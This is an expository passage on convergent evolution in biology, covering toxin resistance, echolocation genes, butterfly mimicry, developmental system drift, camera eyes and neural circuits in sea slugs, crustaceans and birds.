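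Kuznetsov, Vlasenko and Magarlamov (2025), in *Voltage-Gated Sodium Channel Substitutions Underlying Tetrodotoxin Resistance in Nemerteans*, examined the regions of the sodium channel that bind tetrodotoxin in 22 species of ribbon worm. Sixteen species had substitutions already known to provide resistance in other animals. Ribbon worms and snakes last shared an ancestor more than 500 million years ago.

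The part of a sodium channel that tetrodotoxin binds to also has to let sodium through, which limits how the channel can change to escape the toxin. Feldman, Brodie and colleagues (2012) concluded in *Constraint shapes convergence in tetrodotoxin-resistant sodium channels of snakes* that this trade-off between resistance and normal function made the snakes' molecular changes predictable. Experiments on two species of garter snake support this conclusion, because their resistant muscle channels work less well and muscles from resistant snakes perform worse. Evolutionary history also matters, since extreme resistance requires a change in the muscle channel and evolved only in snakes whose nerve channels were already resistant.

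Different amino acids can replace the original one at the same site. *The skin microbiome facilitates adaptive tetrodotoxin production in poisonous newts* reports that four of the rough-skinned newt's six sodium channels separately lost the same ring-shaped amino acid, with cysteine, serine or alanine taking its place. Not every resistant animal has the expected change. *Genome Analysis of Lagocephalus sceleratus* reports that this pufferfish lacks the usual replacements in one region of a muscle-channel gene, where two other pufferfishes have them.

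Animals that eat milkweeds or toads ingest cardiac glycosides, poisons that block the sodium pump, an enzyme that moves sodium out of cells and potassium in. According to *Molecular Screening for Potential Resistance to Toxic Invasive Prey*, experimenters can alter the pump's sensitivity by changing many positions, but the replacements in resistant insects cluster at positions 111 and 122. Some grasshoppers also have two extra amino acids inserted nearby. Resistance therefore tends to evolve through only some of the mutations that could provide it.

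Side effects probably account for much of the gap. *Na,K-ATPase α1 and β-subunits show distinct localizations in the nervous tissue* reports that many resistant animals have extra copies of the pump gene, which can compensate for reduced enzyme activity. Epistasis also matters, and *Adaptive substitutions underlying cardiac glycoside insensitivity in insects exhibit epistasis in vivo* documents it in living insects. But the same solution can still work in distantly related animals. *Constraints on the evolution of toxin-resistant Na,K-ATPases have limited dependence on sequence* (2022) reports that the constraints on resistant pumps depend little on how far the proteins have diverged overall. The toxin binds to a part of the pump that has changed very little among animals, so distant relatives still face much the same problem.

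Few mutations can protect a protein from a toxin that binds to one small part of it, because a useful mutation has to weaken the binding while leaving that part working. Haemoglobin's oxygen affinity, by contrast, depends on the balance between two shapes of the whole molecule, and replacements in many places can shift that balance slightly. This difference helps explain why ribbon worms and snakes resemble each other more closely at the toxin's binding site than many highland birds do in their haemoglobin.

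Resistant species that share changes at the binding site can still differ in other ways. Zhu, Zhu and Zhen (2026), in *Genomic basis of adaptation to cardiac glycosides in three insect orders*, found that several other gene families had also changed convergently. Some families, including one group of taste receptors, had expanded in only two of the three species.

### The echolocation dispute

Haemoglobin researchers could test whether a shared replacement had any effect, but most whole-genome comparisons cannot show this. Bats and toothed whales (the group that includes dolphins) separately evolved echolocation, the ability to locate objects from the echoes of their own calls. *Genome-wide signatures of convergent evolution in echolocating mammals*, published in 2013 by Parker, Tsagkogeorga and colleagues, started a long dispute about these animals. It compared 2,326 genes across 22 mammals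 and reported signs of convergence in nearly 200, including many linked to hearing.

Their main measure did not count shared amino acids. For each position in a protein, Parker and colleagues calculated how well the data fitted the accepted family tree, and how well they fitted a deliberately wrong tree that grouped the echolocating animals together:

ΔSSLS = log L(accepted tree) − log L(wrong tree)

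Here L is the probability of the observed amino acids under a given tree. A negative average across a gene counted as support for convergence. However, a position can fit the wrong tree better for other reasons, such as unrelated changes elsewhere in the tree.

Thomas and Hahn, in *Determining the Null Model for Detecting Adaptive Convergence from Genomic Data* (2015), re-examined the 117 genes with the strongest support for convergence between bats and dolphins, looking for positions where the dolphin and the bats had separately acquired the same amino acid. The dolphin shared such a change with one group of echolocating bats in 11 genes and with the other group in two. No gene had such a change shared by the dolphin and all the echolocating bats.

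Thomas and Hahn also compared 6,400 genes in a larger analysis, using the cow as a baseline. Cows do not echolocate, but they are as distantly related to bats as dolphins are.

| Genes with convergent replacements | Bat and dolphin | Bat and cow |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All genes | 1,372 | 1,951 |
| Sensory genes, out of 105 | 22 | 22 |
| Genes with signs of positive selection in both species | 91 | 157 |

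Compared with the cow's figure, a count of 1,372 genes is not strong evidence of convergence. *What Has Genomics Taught An Evolutionary Biologist?* explains that proteins often arrive at the same amino acid by chance because there are only 20. A second team independently found that echolocating mammals had generally converged no more than comparable mammals that do not echolocate. The same was true of 29 hearing-related proteins that had supposedly converged more than others.

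Later studies confirmed that echolocating mammals have no excess of convergent replacements across the genome, but did find an excess in some hearing genes. Marcovitz, Turakhia and colleagues (2017) counted 770 convergent replacements at highly conserved positions in echolocating bats and whales, while control comparisons gave between 701 and 770. They then tested 4,300 categories of gene function for an unusual concentration of these replacements. The top category, with 25 replacements in 18 genes, was genes whose mutations can damage the cochlear ganglion, the nerve cells that carry signals from the inner ear to the brain. No category was significant in the control comparisons.

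Convergent changes can be concentrated in relevant genes even without adaptation. When Marcovitz and colleagues compared mammals that live underground, they found the strongest concentration in vision genes, though these animals' eyes have degenerated. Proteins that no longer matter much can change more freely, and some will change in the same way by chance. The vision genes also had an excess of positions where two species had changed to different amino acids, as expected from decay. The cochlear genes had no such excess, so adaptation is a better explanation for them.

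Liu, Qi and colleagues (2018), in *Genomic and functional evidence reveals molecular insights into the origin of echolocation*, used a similar control and looked at when the changes happened. In 104 hearing-related genes, they counted 34 convergent replacements and 31 divergent ones (changes at the same position to different amino acids) between the ancestor of toothed whales and echolocating bats, compared with 16 and 33 in the control. The difference is only modestly significant (p = 0.036), but they found no such difference for the ancestor of all whales, which probably could not echolocate. Together with the cochlear result, this suggests a small amount of adaptive convergence in hearing genes that genome-wide totals are too coarse to detect.

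### Prestin

The strongest evidence concerns prestin, a motor protein in the inner ear's outer hair cells that helps amplify sound. Liu and colleagues reconstructed two ancestral whale prestins and measured 1/α, which describes how gradually the protein responds to a change in voltage. In the ancestor of all whales, 1/α was 38.1 millivolts, close to the value in a living fin whale, which does not echolocate. In the ancestor of toothed whales, it was 54.2 millivolts, within the range of living toothed whales.

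The toothed-whale ancestor shared two replacements with echolocating bats, at positions 392 and 497. Adding both to the older protein raised 1/α to 48.7, and reversing both in the later one lowered it to 42.0. The two replacements produce roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the difference in 1/α between the two ancestral proteins. From earlier experiments, researchers had attributed the rise in 1/α to a different shared replacement, at position 7, and a change in another property of prestin to one at position 384. More than one shared replacement probably contributes.

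These experiments show that prestin converged in function partly through the same amino-acid changes. They do not establish how much prestin contributes to high-frequency hearing. Across the mammals that Liu and colleagues compared, 1/α correlated with the frequency at which a species hears best (0.77), but after they corrected for shared ancestry, the correlation fell to 0.34 and was no longer significant. The sample was small, and other genes also affect hearing. According to *PolyQ length-based molecular encoding of vocalization frequency in FOXP2*, no known convergent mutation in hearing proteins is shared by all mammals that specialise in high frequencies.

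## Similar bodies built by different development

The prestin experiments traced convergence to a few amino acids in one protein. Convergence in body parts is harder to trace, because many genes act in sequence to build a body part as an animal grows. Two animals can use the same gene and develop the same body part, yet the gene may have a different function in each. The clearest experimental evidence of this comes from butterflies.

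### Why toxic butterflies look alike

*Heliconius* butterflies live in the American tropics and are unpalatable to birds. Their bright wing patterns warn birds not to eat them, but birds have to attack some butterflies before they learn what a pattern means. Ben Chehida and colleagues point out that toxic species with the same pattern share the losses from these attacks.

In the 1870s, the naturalist Fritz Müller calculated how two toxic species benefit from sharing a warning pattern. Suppose that local birds kill 500 butterflies with a given pattern before they learn to avoid it, and that a common toxic species has 9,000 butterflies and a rare one has 1,000. If their patterns differ, each species loses 500, which is about 6% of the common species and half of the rare one. If their patterns match, the birds kill 500 in total, about 450 of the common species and 50 of the rare one, so each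 loses 5%. For species of sizes a and b, the reductions in the share killed are in the ratio b² to a², so the rare species benefits 81 times as much as the common one in this example.

Selection pushes toxic species in the same area towards a common pattern. Biologists call this Müllerian mimicry, to distinguish it from cases where a harmless species mimics a toxic one.

Three pairs of *Heliconius* species in Central America have almost perfectly matching wing patterns. Each pair has one species from the *H. erato* branch of the genus and one from the *H. melpomene* branch. The branches separated about 12 million years ago, but the matching patterns evolved only within the last 2.5 to 4.5 million years. There is no evidence that the two branches interbreed, so the paired species probably did not get their patterns by exchanging alleles.

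### Removing *WntA*

In *Interplay between Developmental Flexibility and Determinism in the Evolution of Mimetic Heliconius*, Concha, Wallbank and colleagues (2019) tested whether these partners build their patterns in the same way. They disabled *WntA*, a gene whose protein carries signals between cells. In a caterpillar's developing wing, *WntA* is active in areas that correspond to parts of the adult pattern, well before any coloured scales form. The protein barely differs across the genus, and species differ mainly in the regulatory DNA that controls where the gene is active.

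Wings suit this kind of experiment. According to *From Patterning Genes to Process* (2020), each scale grows from one cell and generally contains a single pigment. The cells hardly move during development, so researchers can match a spot on the larval wing to the corresponding spot on the adult wing.

Concha and colleagues injected butterfly eggs with the gene-editing system CRISPR one to three hours after laying. CRISPR cuts a chosen gene, and errors in the cell's repair of the cut can disable the gene. The edit reached only some cells, so many butterflies had both edited and unedited patches on their wings. About 30% of the adults that emerged had visibly altered wings. The experiment covered 12 species and 10 further colour forms, including the three matching pairs.

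Removing *WntA* had different effects on the two partners' wings in every pair, which suggests that the gene did not do the same job in both.

| Pair | *H. erato* branch, without *WntA* | *H. melpomene* branch, without *WntA* |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* | Red replaces black across much of the inner forewing | Red spreads much less, and a small yellow patch appears |
| *H. sapho* and *H. cydno* | The forewing band spreads far towards the body | A small black wedge disappears, and the outer edge gets blacker |
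| *H. hewitsoni* and *H. pachinus* | Yellow spreads over all of the forewing except the tip | The black pattern changes near the tip and towards the body, but not across the middle |

In the first pair, losing *WntA* changed 21.5% of the forewing in *H. erato* but only about 10% in *H. melpomene* (Van Belleghem, Alicea Roman and colleagues, 2020, *Perfect mimicry between Heliconius butterflies is constrained by genetics and development*).

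These butterflies share the *WntA* gene and a wing pattern, but the gene plays a different role in each partner. Comparing only the finished wings, or only lists of the genes involved, would not reveal this. Maps of where *WntA* is active in the larval wing do differ between partners, but they can mislead about how much the pattern depends on the gene, so researchers had to remove it to find out. *WntA* is intensely active in the middle of *H. melpomene*'s forewing, yet removing it there shifted the edge of the red band only slightly. Concha and colleagues suggest that other genes perform some of the same functions in that area.

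### Which roles stay the same

The role of *WntA* was more consistent within one species. In all ten forms of *H. erato* that Concha and colleagues edited, another colour replaced black on the inner forewing, but that colour varied. In the Panamanian form it was red, because *WntA* normally keeps a second gene, *optix*, switched off there, and *optix* makes scales red. In some yellow-banded forms the new scales were yellow, even across a red patch where *optix* is normally active. A Peruvian form that looks very like the Panamanian one also gained yellow. The links between *WntA* and the genes that respond to it have therefore changed even within one species.

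The effect of *optix* on a scale has been more stable. When Ben Chehida and colleagues disabled it in *Mechanitis messenoides*, a butterfly whose lineage split from that of *Heliconius* about 80 million years ago, orange scales turned black. Losing *optix* also turns red scales black in *Heliconius*. The difference may be because *optix* helps set a scale's colour, while *WntA* helps mark cells' positions on the wing. A positional signal can acquire new effects as other genes start or stop responding to it.

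Even so, *High level of novelty under the hood of convergent evolution*, by Van Belleghem, Ruggieri and colleagues, found that the regulation of *optix* had diverged considerably within a mimetic pair, although the gene had the same role in red colouring. The study compared gene activity and accessible DNA in the pair's developing wings. Evidence about individual stretches of regulatory DNA is mixed. In *Deep Convergence, Shared Ancestry, and Evolutionary Novelty in the Genetic Architecture*, four of seven likely regulatory stretches near *optix* and *WntA* in *H. melpomene* show some homology to those in *H. erato*. *The genetic architecture of adaptation* reports that the regions controlling one forewing pattern are broadly the same in the two species, but their exact positions suggest separate origins.

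Differences in development may also leave small traces in the finished pattern. Van Belleghem, Alicea Roman and colleagues measured the forewing bands of 14 matching populations of *H. erato* and *H. melpomene* and found slight but consistent mismatches. One mismatch, at the outer edge of the red band, covers about 1% of the forewing and overlaps an area where *WntA* affects colour in *H. erato* but not in *H. melpomene*. Development may be preventing a perfect match there, but it may also be that birds ignore so small a difference, so selection doesn't remove it.

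### Developmental system drift

The two branches' wings had been evolving separately for millions of years before their patterns converged, which may help explain why they built similar patterns differently. But development can also diverge while a trait stays the same. *Developmental system drift and flexibility in evolutionary trajectories* (True and Haag, 2001) named this process *developmental system drift*, in which species keep a trait inherited from a common ancestor while the genes and interactions that produce it change. *Understanding developmental system drift* (McColgan and DiFrisco, 2024) excludes the *Heliconius* patterns because they evolved separately. However, the butterflies inherited their shared set of patterning genes, and the regulation of those genes has drifted.

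The best-known example is the vulva of nematode worms, the opening through which they lay eggs. *Caenorhabditis elegans* and *Pristionchus pacificus* last shared an ancestor 250 to 420 million years ago. In both species the vulva develops from the same three cells on the worm's underside. The middle cell produces the inner part and its two neighbours produce the front and back.

In *C. elegans*, the anchor cell in the gonad releases a growth factor, EGF. This triggers a chain of reactions in nearby cells, and the middle cell then signals to its neighbours to form the outer parts of the vulva. *P. pacificus* relies instead on Wnt proteins, the family that includes *WntA*'s protein. Wang and Sommer (2011), in *Antagonism of LIN-17/Frizzled and LIN-18/Ryk*, report that 99% of *P. pacificus* worms without *bar-1*, a gene that relays Wnt signals, had no vulva. Killing the cells that form the gonad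 had the same effect. In *C. elegans*, losing *bar-1* causes an earlier defect, in which cells fail to become capable of forming a vulva. Researchers still dispute whether Wnt signals also help to trigger vulva formation in that species.

The receptor LIN-17 has the reverse of its usual effect in *P. pacificus*. Receptors in its family pass Wnt signals into cells in most animals, but here LIN-17 seems to soak up a Wnt protein released in the tail, which keeps the excess from reaching the cells that form the vulva.

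Experiments that remove one gene at a time can miss such roles. In *P. pacificus*, 83% of worms lacking the Wnt gene *mom-2* still had a normal vulva, as did 93% of those lacking the receptor gene *lin-18*. Only 2% of worms lacking both genes had a normal vulva.

In a third species, *Oscheius tipulae*, the anchor cell first causes all three cells to adopt the outer fate, and only later causes the daughters of the middle cell to form the inner part. Vargas-Velazquez, Besnard and Félix (2019), in *Necessity and Contingency in Developmental Genetic Screens*, identified mutations that disrupt this process. One was in the regulatory DNA of the EGF gene, so this worm also uses EGF. Others were in the genes for semaphorin and its receptor plexin, a signalling system that had never turned up in similar searches in *C. elegans*.

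### How a network can change while its output stays the same

Drift can depend on redundancy. In *System drift in the evolution of plant meristem development*, Van der Jagt, Oud and Vroomans (2026) simulated the evolution of gene networks in the growing tips of plants. Selection acted on where two of the 14 genes were active at the end of development. Once populations had evolved the right pattern, they copied the most successful populations and let the copies evolve separately for another 50,000 generations. Fitness hardly changed in most copies, but their networks diverged, and even links that had lasted for thousands of generations disappeared.

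In one lineage, gene 0 activated gene 8, and for a long time the network failed without that link. Then a mutation allowed gene 5 to activate gene 8 as well. The old link now mattered less, so a later mutation could remove it with little harm. The new link had become essential, although selection had favored the same pattern throughout.

Drift can also follow from adaptation elsewhere in the body, because many genes affect more than one trait. A mutation may spread because it improves one trait, even though it makes another worse. Selection then favours mutations in other genes that restore the second trait, so the species ends up with the same second trait as its relatives but builds it differently.

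Nobody knows how common drift is. McColgan and DiFrisco describe a study in which researchers suppressed 1,333 matching genes in *C. elegans* and its close relative *C. briggsae*. The effects differed for 679 genes, but only 91, about 7% of the 1,333, were strong candidates for a real difference in function. Some developmental mechanisms have also survived largely unchanged over very long periods. Shared ancestry thus makes a shared mechanism more likely, but an organ may develop differently in two species even if both inherited it and always needed it.

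### Camera eyes, part by part

Vertebrates and cephalopods (octopuses, squid and their relatives) both have camera eyes, in which one lens focuses an image onto a retina. Their last common ancestor lived more than 500 million years ago and probably had only simple light-sensing organs.

Optics explains the most striking similarity, which is between the lenses of squid and fish. Under water, the front surface of the eye bends light very little, because the tissue and the water have similar refractive indices. The lens has to do nearly all the focusing, and a ball is the best shape for the job. If a uniform ball of radius R has a refractive index m times that of the fluid around it, its focal length is

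f = mR / (2(m − 1))

The densest lens material in fish and squid has a refractive index of about 1.52, compared with 1.34 for the surrounding fluid. A uniform ball of this material would have a focal length of about 4 times its radius, but fish and squid lenses have a focal length of about 2.5 times their radius. To match this, a uniform ball would need an index of about 1.67, which is more than lens proteins can provide. Instead, both groups' lenses are densest at the centre and become gradually less dense towards the edge. Light bends continuously as it passes through the lens, which shortens the focal length. The gradient also brings light from the middle and the edge of the lens to the same focus, which a uniform ball cannot do. Human lenses are flatter because our eyes work in air, where the cornea does most of the focusing.

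| Part | Vertebrates | Cephalopods | Similar? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layout | One lens, a dark chamber and a retina | The same | Yes, because of optics |
| Lens shape in water | A ball, densest at the centre | The same | Yes, because of optics |
| Main lens proteins | Relatives of stress proteins, among others | Mostly relatives of a detoxifying enzyme | No |
| Origin of the retina | An outgrowth of the brain | An infolding of the body surface | No |
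| Retina orientation | Light crosses nerve cells before it reaches the photoreceptors | Photoreceptors face the light | No |
| Photoreceptor type | Ciliary | Rhabdomeric | No |
| Light-sensitive protein | An opsin | An opsin from another branch of the family | Partly, because of shared ancestry |
| Regulatory genes | *Pax6* and others | *Pax6* and others | Partly, because of shared ancestry |

A lens needs proteins that stay transparent and dissolved at very high concentrations for years. Many proteins can do this, and each lineage adapted proteins it already had. Optics determines how dense the lens must be at each point, but not which protein supplies that density.

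Vertebrate and cephalopod eyes both produce good images, but their retinas face opposite ways because the eyes develop differently. In vertebrates, the brain bulges outwards and folds into a cup, which leaves the photoreceptors facing away from the light. The nerve fibres lie in front of the retina and pass back through it, which creates a blind spot. Cephalopod photoreceptors face the light and their fibres leave from behind, so there is no blind spot.

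The photoreceptors in vertebrate and cephalopod eyes respond to light in opposite ways. In vertebrates, the light-catching membrane grows from a hair-like structure called a cilium, and light closes channels in the cell, making its voltage more negative. Cephalopod eyes use rhabdomeric photoreceptors, in which the membrane forms tiny finger-like projections and light opens channels, making the voltage more positive. In 2004, Detlev Arendt and colleagues found ciliary photoreceptors in the brain of a ragworm whose eyes use rhabdomeric ones. The common ancestor of ragworms, cephalopods and vertebrates probably had both types, and vertebrates and cephalopods later evolved camera eyes that use different ones.

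### Deep homology

The gene *Pax6* helps eyes develop in vertebrates, cephalopods and insects. Mice and people with one damaged copy have malformed eyes, and fruit flies that lack one of their versions of the gene have small eyes or none. In 1995, Georg Halder, Patrick Callaerts and Walter Gehring switched on the fly gene in tissue that would normally become wings, legs and antennae, and extra eyes grew there. The mouse gene had the same effect, as did the squid gene in a later experiment. All the extra eyes were compound eyes, like a fly's. The mouse and squid genes could start eye development in a fly, but the fly's other genes determined what kind of eye developed.

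Separately evolved eyes use the same inherited regulatory gene, *Pax6*, which makes them a case of deep homology. The usual explanation is that the common ancestor already had light-sensitive cells, perhaps paired with pigment cells that shaded them from one side, and a network of genes including *Pax6* that controlled their development. Each lineage then added its own lens, chamber and retina. An alternative explanation, that eyes use *Pax6* because few other genes could fill its role, is harder to reconcile with the gene's varied other functions.

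Biologists are unsure how much of an eye-building network the ancestor had. *Pax6* also helps to form the brain, nose and pancreas, and some flatworms can regrow their eyes when researchers suppress it. The ancestor may have used the gene mainly to lay out the head, and several lineages may have recruited it later for more elaborate eyes. Atsushi Ogura, Kazuho Ikeo and Takashi Gojobori reported in 2004 that 729 of 1,052 genes active in the octopus eye were also active in the human eye, but this overlap does not establish a common mechanism, because many genes are active in nearly every tissue.

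Shared inheritance still makes some famous cases of convergence less independent than they look. In 1977, Luitfried von Salvini-Plawen and Ernst Mayr estimated that eyes had evolved separately at least 40 times. If 40 lineages had each started without light-sensitive cells and all come to use the control gene *Pax6*, we could conclude that selection for vision strongly favours that gene. But if they inherited its use from one ancestor, the 40 cases are closer to a single observation, and mainly show that lineages tend to keep a working control gene.

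The same caution applies to butterflies. *Optix and cortex/ivory/mir-193 again* notes that a similar developmental basis for mimicry is perhaps unsurprising among species of one genus. Graded ball lenses are better evidence of what a selection pressure can produce by itself, because the common ancestor of fish and squid almost certainly had no such lens.

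## Neural circuits and brains behind similar behaviour

Two sea slug species can swim in the same way with differently wired neurons, just as two nematode species can form the same organ through different signals. Sea slugs are useful for this kind of comparison because many of their neurons are large and can be identified individually by position, shape and chemistry. Researchers can find the same neuron in other members of the species, and often its homologue in other species. In most brains, they can match only regions or broad types of cell.

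### One swimming movement, two wirings

*Melibe leonina* and *Dendronotus iris* swim by flattening their bodies and bending them left and right, and each cycle takes about three seconds. Sakurai (2017), in *Melibe and Dendronotus Dynamic Clamp paper*, considers the movement homologous because every family in their group has members that swim this way. Newcomb, Sakurai and colleagues (2013), in *Homology and Homoplasy of Swimming Behaviors and Neural Circuits in the Nudipleura*, had left open the possibility that the two species evolved it separately.

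A circuit called a *central pattern generator* produces the rhythm. In its simplest form, a neuron on the left and a matching neuron on the right inhibit each other, so one stays silent while the other fires, and then they swap. In *Melibe*, two neurons on each side, Si1 and Si2, fire together and inhibit their counterparts on the other side. Another pair, Si3, regulates the length of the cycle. In *Dendronotus*, Si3 is part of the core circuit and drives other neurons. Si1 does not inhibit the cells on the other side, and it fires irregularly while the rhythm continues without it.

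Sakurai and Paul Katz tested whether the wiring explained how each circuit worked. They used curare, a plant poison, to block the synapses through which Si3 affects other neurons. Then they made artificial synapses with a technique called *dynamic clamp*. Electrodes record the voltages of two neurons, and a computer repeatedly calculates the current that a synapse between them would produce. A standard formula is

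I = g · s(V₁) · (V₂ − E)

where V₁ and V₂ are the voltages of the sending and receiving neurons, g is the strength of the synapse, s rises from 0 to 1 as the sending neuron becomes active, and E is the voltage towards which the synapse pushes the receiving neuron. The equipment injects this current into the receiving neuron as fast as the computer can calculate it. Experimenters can therefore restore a blocked connection, or add one that the species does not have.

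Curare slowed the rhythm in *Melibe* but stopped it in *Dendronotus*. In both species, artificial copies of the blocked synapses restored the normal rhythm. Sakurai and Katz then connected the neurons of a *Dendronotus* brain in curare in the pattern of *Melibe*'s core circuit. The rhythm returned, and the neurons fired much as *Melibe*'s do in curare. In the study's abstract (reprinted by Neuroscience News), they conclude that the connections themselves could explain why the two species respond differently to curare.

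The electrodes recorded the brain's signals for swimming, but no slug actually swam with the other species' connections. The experiment still shows more than a comparison of the two species could, because their neurons might have differed in many ways besides wiring. In the experiment, one species' neurons produced the alternating rhythm with either set of connections.

Charuni Gunaratne, Sakurai and Katz (2017) looked at Si1 in two more species. *Flabellina iodinea* evolved side-to-side swimming separately, and *Tritonia diomedea* swims by bending up and down.

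| Species | Swimming movement | Does Si1 fire in time with it? | Inhibition between the left and right Si1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Melibe* | Side to side | Yes | Direct |
| *Dendronotus* | Side to side, probably inherited along with *Melibe*'s | No | None |
| *Flabellina* | Side to side, evolved separately | Yes | Through other neurons |
| *Tritonia* | Up and down | No | Direct |

Si1 has the same role in *Melibe* as in *Flabellina*, which evolved the movement independently. It has a different role in *Dendronotus*, which probably inherited the movement from the same ancestor as *Melibe*. The direct connections are most similar in *Melibe* and *Tritonia*, which swim differently from each other. In these four species, a biologist could not have predicted how Si1 connects to its partner from either the movement or the family tree.

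### Different swimmers that use the same neurons

*Tritonia* supports predictability better when compared with *Pleurobranchaea californica*, another slug that escapes predatory sea stars by bending up and down. Their lineages separated about 125 million years ago and probably evolved the movement independently. *Tritonia*'s pattern generator has only ten neurons, with three DSIs, one C2 and one VSI on each side. *Pleurobranchaea*'s circuit contains homologues of DSI and C2, with similar connections and activity.

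Other slugs also have these neurons, so the two lineages did not have to evolve them for swimming. Newcomb and colleagues list DSI homologues in ten genera, some of which cannot swim. In several of the ten, the DSIs speed up crawling. The two lineages apparently evolved swimming by recruiting neurons that already influenced movement, which makes it parallel evolution in much the same sense as the reuse of a gene.

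*Parallel evolution of serotonergic neuromodulation underlies independent evolution of rhythmic motor behavior* (2013) compares *Tritonia* and *Pleurobranchaea* with *Hermissenda crassicornis*, which has both kinds of neuron but does not swim up and down. In the two swimmers, the DSIs release serotonin, which changes the strength of C2's synapses. A drug that blocks serotonin receptors stopped both this effect and the swimming, while injecting serotonin made the animals swim. In *Hermissenda*, the DSI homologues did not change the strength of C2's synapses, and serotonin did not trigger swimming. The convergence therefore includes both some of the circuit's parts and a way of adjusting the circuit.

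The match is incomplete. *Pleurobranchaea*'s circuit includes a neuron, A3, that researchers have not found in *Tritonia* despite more than 40 years of recording in the area where it should be, and no one has found a VSI in *Pleurobranchaea*. The common ancestor may also have already swum by bending its body up and down, in which case both species would have inherited the shared neurons. Newcomb and colleagues think separate origins are more likely, partly because only 2 to 3% of nudibranchs, the group that includes *Tritonia*, are known to swim.

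None of the neurons that generate the rhythm for up-and-down swimming belong to the circuits that generate side-to-side swimming in *Melibe* or *Dendronotus*. The kind of movement therefore helps to predict which neurons take part, at least among slugs that all inherited a similar set, but it predicts less well how those neurons connect.

### Many settings for one rhythm

Circuits with the same neurons and wiring diagram can still differ in the strengths of their connections. A cluster of neurons in crabs and lobsters controls the *pyloric rhythm*, which moves part of the stomach. Three kinds of neuron fire in a fixed order: PD (together with a pacemaker cell called AB), then LP, then PY. In *Similar network activity from disparate circuit parameters*, Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) simulated this circuit to find out how precisely an animal would have to set the circuit's parameters.

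Their model had one neuron of each kind and seven inhibitory synapses. They chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differed in the ion channels that shape a neuron's activity. Each synapse could have one of five strengths, from zero to strong enough to override the receiving neuron, and the three synapses onto PY had a sixth. The number of possible circuits was

(5 × 5 × 6) × 5⁴ × 6³ = 20,250,000

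and they simulated all of them.

About 4 million circuits, or 20%, fired in the right order. Prinz and colleagues then compared these circuits with recordings from 99 lobsters on 15 features of the rhythm, such as its period and the length of each burst. They kept only circuits that fell within two standard deviations of the lobsters' average on every feature. This left 452,516 circuits, or 2.2% of all those tested. These included all 150 combinations of neurons, and six of the seven synapses took every strength tested, from absent to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in real animals.

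One group of 633 circuits matched much more closely than that. All 15 features were within 10% of a chosen circuit's, yet most synapses still varied over the whole range.

Nearly 98% of the circuits failed, so few combinations of settings work. A synapse can be strong or weak provided that other settings compensate for it. The rhythm therefore constrains combinations of settings much more than it constrains each setting separately, and we would learn little about a synapse in one lobster by measuring the same synapse in another.

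A relation like this, in which many mechanisms produce the same function, is called a *many-to-one mapping*. *Mapping circuit dynamics during function and dysfunction* explains that neural circuits are prone to it because they have far more adjustable parameters than their output has dimensions. The lobster model has three neurons with eight types of ion channel each, plus seven synapses, so 31 quantities could vary. Fixing 15 features of the output would typically leave at least 31 − 15 = 16 independent ways to make small changes to the circuit without altering those features.

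Real animals vary as well. *Differential resilience to perturbation of circuits with similar performance* (Marder, 2018) reports two- to sixfold differences between individuals in many of the quantities that matter to this circuit. Crabs all cope well with fairly large changes in temperature or acidity, but under extreme conditions their rhythms break down in different ways. *Hidden synaptic differences in a neural circuit underlie differential behavioral susceptibility* (Sakurai, Tamvacakis and Katz, 2014) found that small differences between the swimming circuits of individual *Tritonia* had no effect on normal swimming but affected how badly an injury disrupted it.

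Circuits with different settings can share weaknesses. *Rhythmic circuit function is more robust to changes in synaptic than intrinsic* describes 100 models of the pyloric circuit with similar rhythms but widely different settings. Random changes disrupted some models sooner than others, but all 100 were more sensitive to changes in their neurons' ion channels than to changes in their synapses. One could have predicted this greater sensitivity in a new model without knowing its settings.

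### Locating a sound

Birds and mammals can both tell where a sound comes from by comparing when it reaches each ear. If the ears are a distance d apart and the sound comes from an angle θ to one side of straight ahead, the difference in arrival time is roughly

Δt = (d / c) sin θ

where c is the speed of sound, about 343 metres per second. For ears 6 cm apart and a sound 30° to one side, Δt is about 87 microseconds, less than a tenth of the duration of a typical nerve impulse. Newcomb and colleagues cite the circuits that detect these differences as a case of independent evolution in birds and mammals.

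In 1948, before anyone had recorded from such neurons, the psychologist Lloyd Jeffress proposed how a brain could do this. In his model, a neuron fires most when signals from both ears reach it together. If the signal from the left ear takes a slightly longer path, the neuron responds best to sounds that reach the left ear slightly earlier, because the extra path cancels the head start. A row of neurons with different delays would form a map, in which the position of the most active neuron gives the direction of the sound.

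Barn owls have almost exactly this arrangement. Catherine Carr and Masakazu Konishi showed in 1990 that nerve fibres from the two ears enter a brainstem nucleus from opposite sides and run across it, so a neuron's depth in the nucleus determines its internal delay. For a time, many researchers expected mammals to have the same map.

Mammals have neurons that detect coincident signals from the two ears, but recordings from small mammals do not fit the rest of Jeffress's model well. In gerbils, most of these neurons respond best to time differences larger than the animal's head can produce, so their peak response does not correspond to the direction of any real sound. The gerbil's brain could instead compare the total activity of the neurons on the left with that of the neurons on the right.

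Such an arrangement makes sense for a small head and low-pitched sounds. The largest time difference a gerbil encounters is about 130 microseconds. A 500-hertz tone repeats every 2,000 microseconds, so the full range from left to right covers only 13% of a cycle. Suppose that a neuron's response follows a cosine curve:

r = ½[1 + cos(2πf(Δt − D))]

where f is the pitch and D is the neuron's preferred time difference. If D is zero, the response changes by only 4% of its maximum over the whole range. If D is a quarter of a cycle, far outside the range, the response changes by 40%, and so gives a much better indication of direction. Barn owls use time differences in much higher sounds. A 5,000-hertz tone repeats every 200 microseconds, so a neuron's response rises and falls within the range of natural delays, and its peak is informative.

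In 2004, Nicol Harper and David McAlpine worked out the best arrangement of neurons for different head sizes and sound frequencies. They concluded that small heads and low frequencies favour two opposed populations of neurons, while larger heads and higher frequencies favour a spread of preferred delays. If this is the whole explanation, owls and gerbils have different circuits because their tasks differ, and "locating sounds by time differences" is too coarse a description of the function.

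Recordings of birds' responses to low-pitched sounds complicate this explanation. In 2015, Nicolas Palanca-Castan and Christine Köppl found that the part of the owl's nucleus that responds to low pitches still fitted a delay-line model, which suggests that ancestry matters as well as pitch. In chickens, they found a modified version of the map at middle and high pitches, but their recordings below a few hundred hertz did not fit any current model.

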